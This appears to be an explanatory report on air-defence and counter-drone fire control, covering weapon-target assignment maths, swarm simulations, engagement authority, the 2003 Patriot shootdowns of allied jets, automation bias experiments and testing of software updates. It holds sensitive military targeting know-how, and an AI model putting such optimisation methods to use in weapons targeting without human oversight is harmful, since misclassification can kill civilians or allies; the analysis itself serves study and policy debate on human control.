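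For drones, weapon assignment depends heavily on three estimates. The first is time to arrival. A drone 2 km away approaching at 20 m/s arrives in 100 seconds, while one 4 km away approaching at 50 m/s arrives in 80. A rule that always selects the closest drone would select the one that arrives later.

The software also predicts the drone's aim point, usually by extending its track. When the drone is 3 km away, a heading error of 2 degrees moves the predicted point by about 105 m, which could be enough to shift it from a fuel depot to an empty field. The prediction is useless if the drone turns near the end of its flight.

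An object's class matters because it suggests warhead size and whether the object is a threat. Suppose a drone would do 8 units of damage if it were armed, and the software gives a 75 per cent probability that it is. Its expected damage is 8 × 0.75 = 6. If the classifier is overconfident and the true probability is 40 per cent, the expected damage should be 3.2.

This kind of score measures what the defenders lose if they fail to stop an attacker, but not the loss if they shoot down a harmless aircraft. Roux and van Vuuren include unknown aircraft among the threats to rank, along with hostile and near-hostile ones. An unidentified airliner could therefore be ranked as a threat, and a low score would protect it only while the weapons had other targets.

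### The assignment problem

The second step has a standard mathematical form, which Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state as follows. Let Vⱼ be the value of target j, meaning the loss if it gets through, and let pᵢⱼ be the probability that weapon i stops it. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 if it does not. The software chooses the x's to minimise

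Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

where each weapon fires at exactly one target. The product is the probability that target j survives every weapon assigned to it, so the sum is the expected loss.

Suppose two threats are worth 10 and 6. Weapon A stops the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7. Weapon B stops them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.1. There are four possible plans:

| Weapon A fires at | Weapon B fires at | Expected loss |
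|---|---|---|
| First threat | Second threat | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.9 = 7.4 |
| First threat | First threat | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 6 = 6.6 |
| Second threat | First threat | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8 |
| Second threat | Second threat | 10 + 6 × 0.3 × 0.9 ≈ 11.6 |

The best single pairing is A against the first threat, which cuts the expected loss by 8. If the software fixes that pairing first, B is best fired at the same threat, which leaves an expected loss of 6.6. Working down the ranking and giving each threat the best weapon left raises the expected loss to 7.4. The best joint plan fires B at the first threat, which is the more valuable one, and A at the second. This reduces the expected loss to 4.8 because B is nearly as good as A against the first threat but almost useless against the second.

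The best plan depends on the value of the second threat. If that value is below about 3.4, it is best to fire both weapons at the first threat and let the second through. Above that, it is best to split them as before. Choosing the best single pairing first gives the right plan below 3.4 and above about 11.4, where A against the second threat becomes the best single pairing, but not in between. The overconfident classifier in the earlier example would therefore change the plan, because its score of 6 is above 3.4 and the correct score of 3.2 is below it.

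### From impossible to milliseconds

With 20 weapons and 20 targets there are 20²⁰ plans, or about 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion every second would need more than three billion years to check them all. Scoring each pairing separately is much quicker but gives wrong answers, because the benefit of one weapon depends on where the others fire. In the example, B reduces the expected loss by 7 if it alone fires at the first threat, but by only 1.4 if A fires at it too. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method guaranteed to stay fast on every large case. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no exact method could solve even the 20-by-20 problem.

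Exact methods have since become very fast on typical cases. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large‐Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch‐Price‐And‐Cut*, solved problems on a laptop in seconds that had previously taken hours. Their software works with patterns, each of which is a set of weapons to fire at one target. Twenty weapons allow more than a million patterns per target, but the software starts with a few, finds the best combination, and adds a new pattern only if it could improve the result. Pytlak and colleagues ran their own version of the method:

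| Targets | Weapons | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.004 s |
| 50 | 100 | 0.03 s |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 s |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 s |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 19 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |

At these speeds, the calculation would take up a negligible part of the time available to a site facing 50 drones. The quality of the plan now depends mainly on the input numbers.

The formula also assumes that weapons miss independently, so it gives a 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent chance that the first threat survives both weapons. If both aim with the same track and that track is badly wrong 10 per cent of the time, the threat survives at least 10 per cent of the time. Adding more weapons that use the same track would not lower that minimum.

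### Firing in rounds

Defenders can often save ammunition by firing, checking the result and firing again only if needed. Two shots that each have a 70 per cent chance of success stop a drone 91 per cent of the time, whether they are fired together or one after the other. Firing the second only after a miss uses an average of 1.3 shots instead of 2.

Pytlak and colleagues tested this by simulating three rounds of fire. After each round, the software drew random numbers to decide which targets had survived, then made a new plan for the remaining weapons. The table compares the average value of the surviving targets over 200 runs with the result of firing everything at once.

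| Weapons | Targets | Value surviving, one round | Value surviving, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 2,458 | About 1,300 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,492 | About 3,500 |

When there were as many weapons as targets, about 40 targets survived whether the weapons were fired all at once or in three rounds, but the targets that survived three rounds were less valuable. Firing in rounds did not help when targets far outnumbered weapons, because each weapon already had its own target.

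The simulation assumed that no new targets arrived and that the defenders knew which targets they had destroyed. It also left out the time each round takes. If an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach its target, a drone flying at 50 m/s comes 1 km closer before the defenders can see whether they need a second shot.

### Simulated swarms

The benefit of joint planning also appears in simulations where the drones move. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, simulated 8 to 12 attacking drones flying towards 4 to 8 sites. The defenders had 10 to 16 interceptor drones, never fewer than the attackers, and each could stop only one. Allen compared three ways of directing them against attackers that made occasional evasive turns:

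| Method | Attackers stopped | Trials with every attacker stopped and no site hit |
|---|---|---|
| Each interceptor chases the nearest attacker | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| A central planner spreads interceptors across the attackers | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| The planner also assumes that attackers will respond as well as they can | 99.1% | 96.8% |

The first row shows why an average interception rate can mislead a buyer. If defenders have an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping each of ten drones, they stop all ten only 11 per cent of the time. Almost all the improvement came from spreading the interceptors. The more elaborate third method added about two percentage points.

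Allen's simulation leaves out much of what makes the task hard. The planner always has the position of every drone and radio contact with every interceptor. All the drones fly at the same height, and the interceptors are always faster. The attackers cannot detect the interceptors, so they make their evasive turns on a schedule. The simulation runs in one-second steps and counts some near passes as hits to avoid missing collisions between steps. Under its typical settings, an interceptor closing from directly behind at 25 m/s scores a hit from about 76 m away. These simplifications affect all three methods, so their ranking is more credible than the 96.8 per cent figure.

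In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) simulated a harder fight, with 50 drones against four fixed effectors that took time to turn and recharge. The drones flew towards an area with three protected zones, which had assigned values of 2, 5 and 10. Palmas trained a neural network by trial and error to choose a target for each effector, and compared it with a hand-written rule in 500 simulated attacks. On average, the drones did 52 per cent of the maximum possible damage when the rule chose the targets and 41 per cent when the network did.

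The comparison gives the network an advantage. The hand-written rule ranks drones by explosive power and current distance from the zones, giving more weight to valuable zones. It does not use speed or heading, so it cannot estimate when or where a drone will arrive. The network receives several past positions of each drone and can learn to infer speed and heading from them. Palmas therefore shows that the network beats one simple rule, but not that it would beat a rule based on time to arrival or an exact solution to the assignment problem. The simulated sensors also locate drones to within about a metre, far more precisely than the 10 m and 30 m cues in the earlier camera example.

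*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates its method with a run in which the defenders stopped all ten attackers within about 140 seconds, but one successful run is little evidence of how often the method works.

Live tests with many drones are rare because they are expensive. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) draws on a contest between US military academies in which each team flew up to 25 drones with model weapons. It reports that assigning each drone a different target worked better than letting each choose the closest enemy, which agrees with Allen's result. It also notes that the cost and staff time of live flights make it impractical to vary the number and type of drones widely.

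Allen's and Palmas's simulations contain no birds, airliners or friendly drones. Every object the software can choose is an attacker, so the simulations can't measure how often a weapon would be assigned to a non-attacker under a given plan.

### Values, costs and safety zones

The zone values of 2, 5 and 10 in Palmas's simulation were chosen rather than measured, and a real system needs similar choices. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) includes several of them as separate parameters in its formula: the value of each target, the cost of each shot, the number of weapons available, a limit on total spending, and the highest acceptable chance that a particular target gets through.

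The basic assignment problem has no cost per shot, so the software fires everything. When Pytlak and colleagues simulated 40 weapons against 20 targets, fewer than one target survived the second round on average, yet the software still fired the remaining 13 or 14 weapons in the third. They note that in practice "no one fires everything they have" and suggest adding a cost for each shot.

Adding a term for interceptor cost forces somebody to choose an exchange rate between money and damage. In the two-by-two example, firing A at the second threat reduces the expected loss by 4.2 units. If a unit of damage is valued at $50,000, a $100,000 interceptor costs the equivalent of 2 units, so the software fires. If a unit is valued at $20,000, the interceptor costs the equivalent of 5 units, so the software lets the second threat through. When the damage includes deaths, the exchange rate puts a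 price on lives.

To limit harm from falling bullets and debris, a commander may set safety zones that forbid a gun to fire in certain directions or an interceptor to hit a drone above houses. Software can ban the affected pairings of weapon and target, or it can penalize each shot according to the expected harm on the ground. A ban is easier to check, but it has to change as the drone moves, because a drone flying at 20 m/s may pass from houses to open ground within 10 seconds.

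The first row below is the original example, and each later row changes one or two of its settings. The expected loss excludes the cost of shots and any harm on the ground.

| Choice | Best plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | A at the second threat, B at the first | 4.8 |
| Second threat worth 3 instead of 6 | Both at the first threat | 3.6 |
| Second threat worth 3, but with at most a 50% chance of getting through | A at the second threat, B at the first | 3.9 |
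| A held in reserve | B at the first threat | 9.0 |
| B forbidden to fire at the first threat | A at the first threat, B at the second | 7.4 |

The two threats behave identically in every row. In the last row, a ban on one weapon also changes the other weapon's target, and an operator who did not know about the ban might think the plan was a mistake.

The assignment also depends on which goal is chosen. If the second threat is worth 3, minimising expected loss means firing both weapons at the first threat, which leaves no chance of stopping both threats. Norkin also describes a version that maximises the probability of stopping every target. This would mean firing one weapon at each threat, with a 49 per cent chance of stopping both.

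### Who sets the numbers and who sees them

Commanders and their staff make some of these choices long before an attack. In the process Roux and van Vuuren describe, commanders and staff identify the high-value sites before deployment, and the rules of engagement limit what the software may propose. During the attack, a fire-control operator sees the tracks, the positions of friendly units and the proposed pairings of weapons with targets. Under South African doctrine, a proposal goes ahead only if the operator sends an order to the weapon's crew.

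If the screen shows only "A to track 2, B to track 1", the operator cannot tell whether the plan depends on a value that a planner entered months ago. A better display would also show the next-best plan and the change that would make it preferable, such as a value below 3.4 for track 2. Manufacturers usually keep how these systems work secret, according to Roux and van Vuuren, so outsiders can rarely check what operators see.

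An operator with 4.5 seconds for each drone could not weigh such details. Commanders therefore need to examine the values beforehand, for example by replaying recorded attacks with different values to see which plans change. They also need a record of who changed a value and when, because a new value can redirect a weapon as effectively as an order.

A learned ranking makes this harder. Palmas intends the network to advise human operators, who could approve or modify its suggestions. But the values of the three zones are not inputs to the network. They affected only the penalties during training, so they are now built into its internal numbers. If a hospital moved into the zone worth 2, nobody could correct the ranking by editing that value, and developers would have to retrain the network.

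## Engagement authority: what the human operator decides

Engagement authority is the right to order an attack on a target. A planner can redirect a weapon by changing a target's value, but someone still has to order the shot or allow it. A named person can hold this authority, or commanders can delegate it to a system mode, which lets the software fire without waiting for an order.

### Who may order a shot

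In US forces, one commander holds authority over air defence for a whole area and delegates it to lower levels. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper on existing doctrine, distinguishes the authority to identify an object, to commit a weapon or aircraft against it, and to engage it. It recommends delegating all three to the lowest practical level. Because these authorities are separate, a commander can let a base identify drones as hostile but keep the decision to fire.

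Delegating engagement authority saves time. Under the U.S. Army's air-defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), when an air battle intensifies, commanders may pass this authority to the leader of an Avenger team, a few soldiers with a vehicle that carries short-range missiles. The commander remains legally and ethically responsible for what the team does.

The drawback is that a team leader usually knows less about friendly aircraft than a headquarters does. The U.S. Army's counter-drone manual tells units to weigh a quicker response against the risk of shooting down friendly drones. In December 2025 the Pentagon also moved authority downwards at home, replacing about ten older memoranda with guidance that gives base commanders more discretion to act against drones, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

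### Weapons control status

Commanders also limit everyone's authority at once by setting a weapons control status. Two of the statuses, "weapons tight" and "weapons free", determine how crews treat unknown aircraft. If a unit is tracking 50 drones and has identified 30 as friendly and 5 as hostile, the choice between these two statuses determines how its crews treat the other 15. A third status, "weapons hold", is stricter than both.

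| Status | What crews may fire at | Permitted targets among the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a higher commander's order | 0 |
| Weapons tight | Objects identified as hostile | 5 |
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | 20 |

The status can differ by type of aircraft, so a brigade might set "free" for drones and "hold" for helicopters. This relies on the software classifying aircraft correctly. If it labels a small helicopter as a drone, the crew will wrongly apply "free" to it.

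Even under the strictest weapons control status, a crew may fire in self-defence without an order. Once software labels an object as a missile flying at the crew, that label is enough to permit them to fire.

### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

In manual mode, the operator selects the target, aims and fires, perhaps with a computer's help. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in the Army, describes the Patriot missile system's two modes, which are both more automated. In semi-automatic mode, the system prepares the engagement but does not fire until the operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it.

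If a distracted or overloaded operator does nothing, a real missile gets through in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system can shoot at a friendly aircraft. Requiring approval therefore protects friendly aircraft better than a veto does, but leaves the defended site more exposed.

People can also control the system before any target appears by limiting when, where and at what it may fire. For example, a commander might allow automatic fire only over the sea, or only at objects faster than any airliner.

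| Point of control | What a person decides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | When to switch automatic fire on and off | A friendly aircraft arrives while it is on |
| Area | Where the system may fire | A misaligned radar puts an aircraft inside the area |
| Target class | Which kinds of object it may attack | The software assigns the wrong class |
| Single shot | Whether to fire at this object now | The operator has only the software's label to go on |
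| Abort | Whether to stop a missile in flight | The flight ends before anyone notices the error |

A system can have several of these controls at once. Phalanx, a short-range gun that defends ships against missiles, relies mainly on activation. Watts told the British Parliament in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that once the crew switches Phalanx to automatic, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate supervision.

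Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few controls once it was activated. Hawley calls it mostly "all-or-none" and traces its logic to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft, and there the same logic was too "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous objects unreliably. In the 1980s, the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army came to trust it.

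### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, was heading straight for them. The object was the Tornado, which had just begun its descent to an air base from about 18,000 feet. Patriot's software classified missiles by flight profile and other features, including the lack of a friendly transponder reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles of this type worldwide. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been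 much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and they did check the label.

| Possible check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Encrypted transponder reply | None came, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without warning its crew |
| Unencrypted code used by all coalition aircraft | The battery had not loaded the codes |
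| Wider air picture from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Watching the flight path for longer | The software would probably have reclassified the aircraft, but the Army had trained crews to fire early |

The inquiry counted the missing unencrypted codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. Waiting was the most promising check, but it would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

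The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not that the software fired by itself. The ministry describes the crew as launching the missile, which fits semi-automatic mode. Hawley's account suggests that Patriot units were generally using automatic mode at the time, so the mode in this case remains uncertain. In either mode, the crew believed the label and intended to fire. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted within the rules and in "perceived self-defense".

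Patriot units had no general air-defence role in the war and could fire at anti-radiation missiles only to protect themselves. A person made the decision to fire and followed the rules, but still shot down an ally because engineers had already determined what the system would classify as an anti-radiation missile when they wrote its criteria.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley reports that they told batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

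On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how the launch happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The agreement made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

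In Hawley's account, radar interference had created the false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and locked onto the nearby F/A-18.

The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the officer did not know that the order amounted to approval to fire. Under the standby rule, the human decision was how to set the launcher's switch rather than whether to engage a particular target, and neither the screen nor the procedure made that obvious.

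Central Command's summary does not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a missile. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, supports Hawley's explanation that Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. This would also explain why the two batteries agreed. If the same interference caused both reports, the second did not independently confirm the first.

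An Army board later recommended reprimanding the directing officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

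Those figures show why a very low error rate was not low enough. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, about one in 20,000. Yet it engaged only 11 targets in total, counting both aircraft, so 18 per cent of its engagements were at friends. (In another incident, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked onto it.)

The board blamed poor transponder identification, a problem training exercises had already revealed, and weak links between air-defence systems. It also criticised the largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Among other changes, it recommended protected return corridors for aircraft and more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

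After a Patriot unit shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force took engagement authority away from Patriot units, even for self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, but the rule was not tested because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The Air Force still held the authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The Army also added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The British inquiry led the head of RAF Strike Command to recommend a transponder check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

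Sources disagree about how much difference better crews could have made. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control. Hawley agrees that crews need more expertise, but doubts that people can supervise such a system reliably, however well the Army trains them. They must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. *Machine Failing* argues that experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, since they had too little time and information to overrule the software. It blames a development process that brought in operators too late to change the design.

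The Tornado case supports that last view more than the F/A-18 case does. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the information to correct the label. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case, the officer did not know that a ready launcher would fire, a fact that training or a clear display could have supplied.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking other evidence. It can make people miss something the computer did not flag, or follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts.

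In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which 80 students performed a simple flight-simulation task. All had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer that signalled when to act. When the computer failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it gave advice that the instruments contradicted, the students followed the advice about two-thirds of the time.

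In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to a decision to fire. In two experiments, more than 500 participants saw brief images from a simulated drone and judged whether they showed enemies or civilians. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants reversed most of the judgements that the robot disputed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

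Also in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a test in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with no experience of AI were slightly wary of it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the most knowledgeable were more balanced in their reliance.

Training does not necessarily remove the bias. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on half of the cases. That group scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for doctors who received sound advice.

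These experiments are good evidence that people defer to wrong advice, but none of them used air-defence crews, and they are a poor guide to how often such a crew would defer. Holbrook's robot was right only by chance, whereas a missile system may be right nearly every time. That makes trusting the system more reasonable and its rare errors harder to spot. The participants also had little at stake. Fear of an incoming missile could make a crew more willing to accept a hostile label, while fear of killing allies could make them less willing.

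The students in the experiments could also have found the right answer on their instruments. The crew that shot down the Tornado got no reply from its transponder, which seemed to confirm the software's mistake. They trusted the software partly out of bias, partly because they were trained to and partly because they had no evidence against it, and the experiments measure only the bias.

### An operator who reviews 1,000 recommendations

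How much an operator helps depends on how many sound shots they block as well as how many errors they catch. Suppose software recommends 1,000 shots, of which 20 are wrong, and an operator catches half of the errors but also rejects 5 per cent of the sound recommendations. The operator prevents 10 wrong shots and blocks 49 right ones (980 × 0.05). Catching half of the errors is optimistic, given how often the students followed bad advice.

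This is worthwhile if, on average, a wrong shot does more than 4.9 times as much harm as a blocked one. That is easily true if the wrong shots would hit airliners and the blocked ones would have stopped small camera drones. It may be false for a ship under missile attack, where one blocked shot could cost hundreds of lives.

The same operator looks very different beside better or worse software.

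| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Wrong shots prevented | Right shots blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 |
| 91 | 45 | 45 |
| 200 | 100 | 40 |

As software improves, an operator whose habits don't change catches fewer errors and blocks slightly more valid shots. This supports limiting human review to doubtful cases but not dropping it, because the errors that remain may be the most serious.

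A heavy workload leaves the operator less time for each threat. If ten threats arrive in 90 seconds, the operator has at most an average of nine seconds for each. If a camera check takes 15 seconds, the operator can check only six of the ten. What happens to the other four depends on the mode. In the table, all 1,000 recommendations arrive in groups like this, and the errors are spread evenly.

| Arrangement | Wrong shots prevented | Right shots blocked |
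|---|---|---|
| Time to check every recommendation | 10 | 49 |
| Approval required, six in ten checked | 14 | 421 |
| Veto only, six in ten checked | 6 | 29 |
| Operator checks only 100 flagged cases, which contain 15 of the errors | 7 or 8 | 4 |

If every shot needs approval, the four unchecked threats get through, and 392 sound shots fail only for lack of time. An operator in that position would probably start approving shots without checking them, and the nominally semi-automatic mode would then work like automatic mode with a delay.

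In the last row, the software fires without review unless it flags a recommendation as doubtful. This arrangement has the best ratio because the operator reviews the cases where errors are most common. With one threat in ten flagged on average, the operator has ample time for a camera check. But the arrangement only works if the software flags the recommendations that are likely to be wrong. The Patriot's software gave the Tornado a definite label, so under a rule like this it might have fired without any review. Doubtful cases may also arrive together, for instance when fog degrades every camera image.

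### Has air defence made human control hollow?

Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that it often has. They studied 28 air-defence systems and several well-known failures, including the Patriot incidents and the downing of Iran Air Flight 655.

Few people dispute that automation in air defence is old and widespread. *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a summary from the study's co-publisher, Drone Wars UK, cites an estimate that 89 states operate automated air defence systems.

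Bode and Watts, drawing on 28 systems, argue that automation has reduced the operator's part in specific decisions to fire. As software took over detection, tracking and classification, operators were left to monitor the software and intervene within seconds or minutes. Hawley describes the same change among crews of one system, the Patriot.

The third step sets a standard for meaningful control. An operator needs to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's output instead of simply trusting it. The 2003 cases show each requirement going unmet. In Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries did not realise, or forgot, that a ready launcher would fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture. The Army had taught both crews to trust the software. More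 recently, investigators of the USS Gettysburg's shots at friendly jets wrote that its captain had "low situational awareness" and that the watch team could not help restore it, according to the article *Five minutes of chaos*.

Finally, they argue that if states keep using these systems and calling the operator's role sufficient, that role becomes the accepted meaning of human control, including for newer weapons. Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, writes that decades of such practice have "incrementally diminished" control in specific situations. Hawley offers some support from inside the Army, noting that US rules have long required "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined, and that developers may treat it as little more than "a warm body" at the console.

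The evidence for a decline is the weakest point. A study of failures can show how control breaks down, but not how often. People who choose their own targets also shoot down friendly aircraft, as a pilot reportedly did over Kuwait in 2026. Showing a decline would require comparing error rates with and without automation.

Defenders of automation reply that the speed of combat makes it necessary. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, and gives ship self-defence as an example. Hawley, despite his criticism, also thinks a mass ballistic missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who had to approve each shot would be overwhelmed.

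The reply is convincing for those attacks, but not for every use of the same equipment. Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles in about a month, not a mass attack. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to decide, and waiting would probably have corrected the label. The need for speed justified automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but not criteria so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them.

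Another reply is that limits set in advance are a form of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject a single standard for every weapon and argue that milder forms of human control may be enough for some defensive systems that attack incoming rockets and missiles, or that operate in very limited surroundings. A commander who allows a gun to fire only at fast objects over an empty stretch of sea has decided whom it could kill, even if nobody approves each shot. That decision may be better than one an operator makes in nine seconds, because the commander has time to examine it.

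This answers the strongest version of Bode and Watts's claim, that control is hollow without a meaningful decision about each shot. But their three requirements still apply earlier, when the limits are set. Whoever sets them has to understand the software, know what else will be in the area and be willing to question the settings. In 2003, the missile criteria were limits that people had set in advance but had not fitted to Iraq. If planners had compared those criteria with the speeds and heights coalition pilots were ordered to fly on their way home, they could have discovered before the war that a Tornado descending to its base would look like a missile.

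## Testing and approving software that keeps changing

Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile might have saved the Tornado in 2003. They would also have changed what a Patriot battery could attack, so the Army would have had to test them before crews relied on them. Any update to fire-control software needs the same testing, even if it may correct a known fault, because earlier tests were done on the version it replaces.

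Defenders need updates because attackers change their drones. If a new drone model is missing from a classifier's training data, developers have to retrain the classifier. If drones stop transmitting, a site that relied on radio receivers needs another kind of sensor. People can die when updates are slow. In 1991, corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran the day after a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers there.

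### How an update changes the targets

An update can change which objects a system attacks without altering the code that fires the weapon. If a program proposes any object with a drone score of at least 0.9 as a target, lowering the threshold to 0.8 means it will also propose an object that scores 0.85. Retraining changes the scores and can make a classifier worse at recognising older drones, as happened with two simulated quadcopters in the *AirGuard* study.

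A new sensor can have a similar effect even if the classifier stays the same. A classifier trained on one radar may give badly calibrated scores when it receives noisier data from another. The new radar may also be misaligned or omit a value such as altitude.

An updated classifier can make fewer errors overall but still make new ones. Suppose the old version mislabels 100 of 10,000 recorded objects and the new one mislabels 80. The new version may have corrected 50 old errors and made 30 new ones. If those 30 are all light aircraft that it now labels as drones, it is more dangerous than the version it replaced. Testers need to examine every object whose label changed, as well as the totals.

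### Kinds of test

| Method | What testers do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check the software against its written requirements | Requirements that are wrong |
| Validation | Check that the system does what its users need in realistic conditions | Conditions the testers left out |
| Live-fire trial | Shoot at real targets | Rare errors, because each shot is expensive |
| Simulation | Run the software against modelled objects and sensors | Anything missing from the model |
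| Regression testing | Repeat old tests after each change | Faults that the old tests never covered |

The missile criteria that matched the Tornado show the difference between verification and validation. Patriot's software could have passed verification by applying the criteria exactly as written, but validation might have shown that they were unsuitable for use in Iraq.

Regression testing checks whether a software change has broken something that used to work. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, describes such a failure in the system that supplies cryptographic keys for military equipment, including friend-or-foe transponders. Users could receive keys over the network until an upgrade broke the connections.

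Repeated tests also lose value if developers keep adjusting the software until it passes them. The software may then fit the recordings used in those tests without being any better on new ones, so testers need to withhold some recordings from the developers.

### Four intercepts at Yuma

Anduril's 2025 trial of Lattice at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona lasted seven days. According to the company's account in DefenseScoop, Lattice integrated a previously undisclosed sensor and effector within hours and made four live-fire intercepts in four attempts. The speed mattered to the Army, whose chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that soldiers could not wait a year for each new sensor or effector (Singsit, 2025, *Anduril's Lattice chosen as US Army's counter‑UAS fire control platform*).

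Four successes are weak evidence of reliability. If the true success rate is p and the shots are independent, the chance of four successes in a row is p⁴. A system that works only half the time would manage this in about one trial out of 16. To find the lowest rate that the result supports with 95 per cent confidence, testers set that chance to 5 per cent:

p⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.47

The trial therefore supports a success rate of at least about 47 per cent. The true rate could be far higher, but showing that would take many more shots.

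| Successes without a failure | Lowest success rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

These figures apply only to attacks like those in the trial. Neither DefenseScoop nor Singsit gives the targets' speeds, distances or the weather. The four intercepts provide almost no information about wrong engagements, because success meant hitting an intended target. To measure them, the organisers would have had to fly friendly or civilian aircraft that the system was supposed to leave alone.

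### Showing that wrong engagements are rare

Suppose a buyer wants 95 per cent confidence that the software attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the real rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n encounters without an error would be 0.999ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

A single error during the test raises the requirement to about 4,700 encounters.

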